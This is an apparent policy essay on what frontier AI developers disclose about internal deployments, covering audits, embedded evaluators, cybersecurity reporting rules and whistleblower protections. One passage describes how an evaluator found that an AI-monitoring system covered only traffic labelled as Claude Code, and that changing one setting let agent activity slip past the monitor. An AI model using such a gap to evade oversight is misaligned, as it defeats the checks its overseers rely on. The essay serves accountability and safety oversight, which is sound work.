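*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, sorts the information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each. Usage information is particularly useful because a capability score can't show whether a model is answering questions or running experiments with access to the company's servers.

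*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommended that, before deploying a model internally, companies write a system card and share it with selected staff and government agencies. It suggested that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return. These incentives would make disclosure more attractive, but a company with a very alarming result might still forgo them and withhold it.

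### Auditors and embedded evaluators

A company can write a good report about safeguards that don't work, so someone has to check the safeguards themselves. Illinois is the first state to require this. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The company can't make payment depend on the findings, and it must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

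The developer still chooses the auditor. The audit also covers only the section of the law on frameworks, release reports and internal-use summaries. The duty to report incidents is in a separate section, so an auditor would check it only indirectly, through what the framework requires about identifying and responding to incidents.

Other states may follow. A bill in the New York State Senate would add outside verification to the RAISE Act. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't.

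Evaluators who work inside a company can test its systems directly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving them access similar to that of the company's own risk staff. During METR's three weeks at Anthropic, its evaluator found that one monitoring system covered only traffic labelled as coming from the coding product Claude Code. Changing one setting removed the label, so the agent's activity bypassed the monitor. An auditor who read only the monitoring policy would probably have missed this.

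METR's work at Anthropic and its investigation at OpenAI were both one-off. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may be more willing to commission such reviews when they expect good results. They recommend continuous assessment, as in other industries. The US nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and a banking regulator keeps staff at banks with over $500 billion in assets.

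Evaluators could disclose their work to the public at four levels:

1. They publish nothing, not even that a review took place.
2. They name the company and give the purpose and dates of the review.
3. They summarise the findings, the access they had and the limits of the work.
4. They publish a detailed report with the supporting evidence.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least quarterly. The company could redact sensitive information, but evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Disclosing only that a review happened could give false reassurance.

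Before the work starts, companies and evaluators should also agree on how detailed the report will be. A company that can choose after seeing the findings will prefer a detailed report if they are good and a bare statement if they are bad, and many readers won't be suspicious enough of the bare statement.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised evaluators ongoing access, and Sam Altman has promised employee-like access at OpenAI. Both commitments are voluntary, so either company could narrow or end the access. Support for mandatory oversight is also less broad than the number of papers suggests, because Stephen Casper co-wrote this proposal, the analysis of internal deployment and the earlier paper on evidence-based policy.

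### Security, secrecy and cost

Companies have serious objections to deeper access. An embedded evaluator may see, sometimes by accident, training methods that would be very valuable to a rival. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, supervision, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. They also say that training data is mainly sensitive in bulk, so a small sample would reveal less. These measures would make large leaks harder, but evaluators would still remember good ideas they saw.

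Legal risk is harder to deal with. A court may order a company to produce documents that it has shared with an evaluator, so the company's lawyers may advise against sharing them. Agreements can require the evaluator to notify the company and seek confidential treatment, but they can't guarantee that a court will grant it.

Audits would strain the supply of evaluators more than the companies' budgets. Keeping two people at each of five companies all year would take ten full-time staff. Their salaries would be small next to the companies' revenue, but ten people is a lot for a small field. Rotating staff to keep them independent would require even more. If too few qualified people are available, a law could produce many poor audits.

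Reporting to governments also creates a store of secrets that spies would want to steal. The state laws reduce this risk by restricting access to the internal-use reports and requiring only summaries, but the reports are harder to verify with less detail. For the most dangerous material, it seems better to let an evaluator examine the full evidence on the company's premises and send the government only conclusions.

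### Reporting duties in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has had mandatory reporting for longer than AI, and China's rule shows that such reporting can give the state more evidence without giving the public any. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. The rule also restricts what researchers may publish before a patch exists.

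In December 2021, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about a severe flaw in the widely used program Log4j. An Alibaba engineer had reported the flaw to the software's maintainers, as coordinated disclosure recommends.

Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* said that attackers based in China had used more zero-days over the previous year, and that this probably reflected the new rule. If so, a law meant to get flaws fixed also supplied attackers with flaws to exploit. The evidence is suggestive at best, because Microsoft could count only detected attacks, and Chinese groups might have used more zero-days anyway.

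The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is narrower. Since 11 September 2026, it has required makers of software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72. Because some attacker already knows of each flaw, a leak from the authorities would do less damage than a leak of China's reports. But the Act doesn't cover the thousands of flaws that Anthropic's models have found and that nobody is known to have exploited. It is also too recent to know whether it has led to faster fixes.

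Theory predicts that the threat of liability stops AI companies from looking for problems, and lawyers' advice suggests the same, but there is little direct evidence. The closest evidence comes from environmental law. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) studied an American programme that reduced penalties for companies that reported their own violations. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity for what they reported. The study measured reporting, not how hard companies had looked for violations. Still, it suggests that AI regulators should combine inspections with lower penalties for companies that find and report their own failures. The three state laws tie fines to the severity of a violation but don't explicitly reduce them for voluntary reporting.

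### Employees who talk to outsiders

Employees can reveal what a company has left out of its reports, but only some have legal protection. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain managers and colleagues. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

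Illinois has similar protections, but its law appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employees' reports made "under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no whistleblower section.

California's list of people to whom an employee can safely report does not include journalists or outside evaluators. Yet much of what the public knows has come through informal channels like these. Kokotajlo told a newspaper about the India tests, and OpenAI researchers told METR about the unauthorised message boards.

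In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

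Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the rules, because an employee who raises a genuine safety concern can still mishandle confidential information, and a company can enforce a legitimate rule selectively against its critics. SB 53 might not help much in such a dispute even if all three were covered employees, because it doesn't protect disclosures to METR.

An agreement made in advance could state what staff may tell an evaluator and who settles disagreements. Charnock and colleagues want such agreements to preserve employees' whistleblowing rights. They also warn that staff may censor themselves when evaluators are present.
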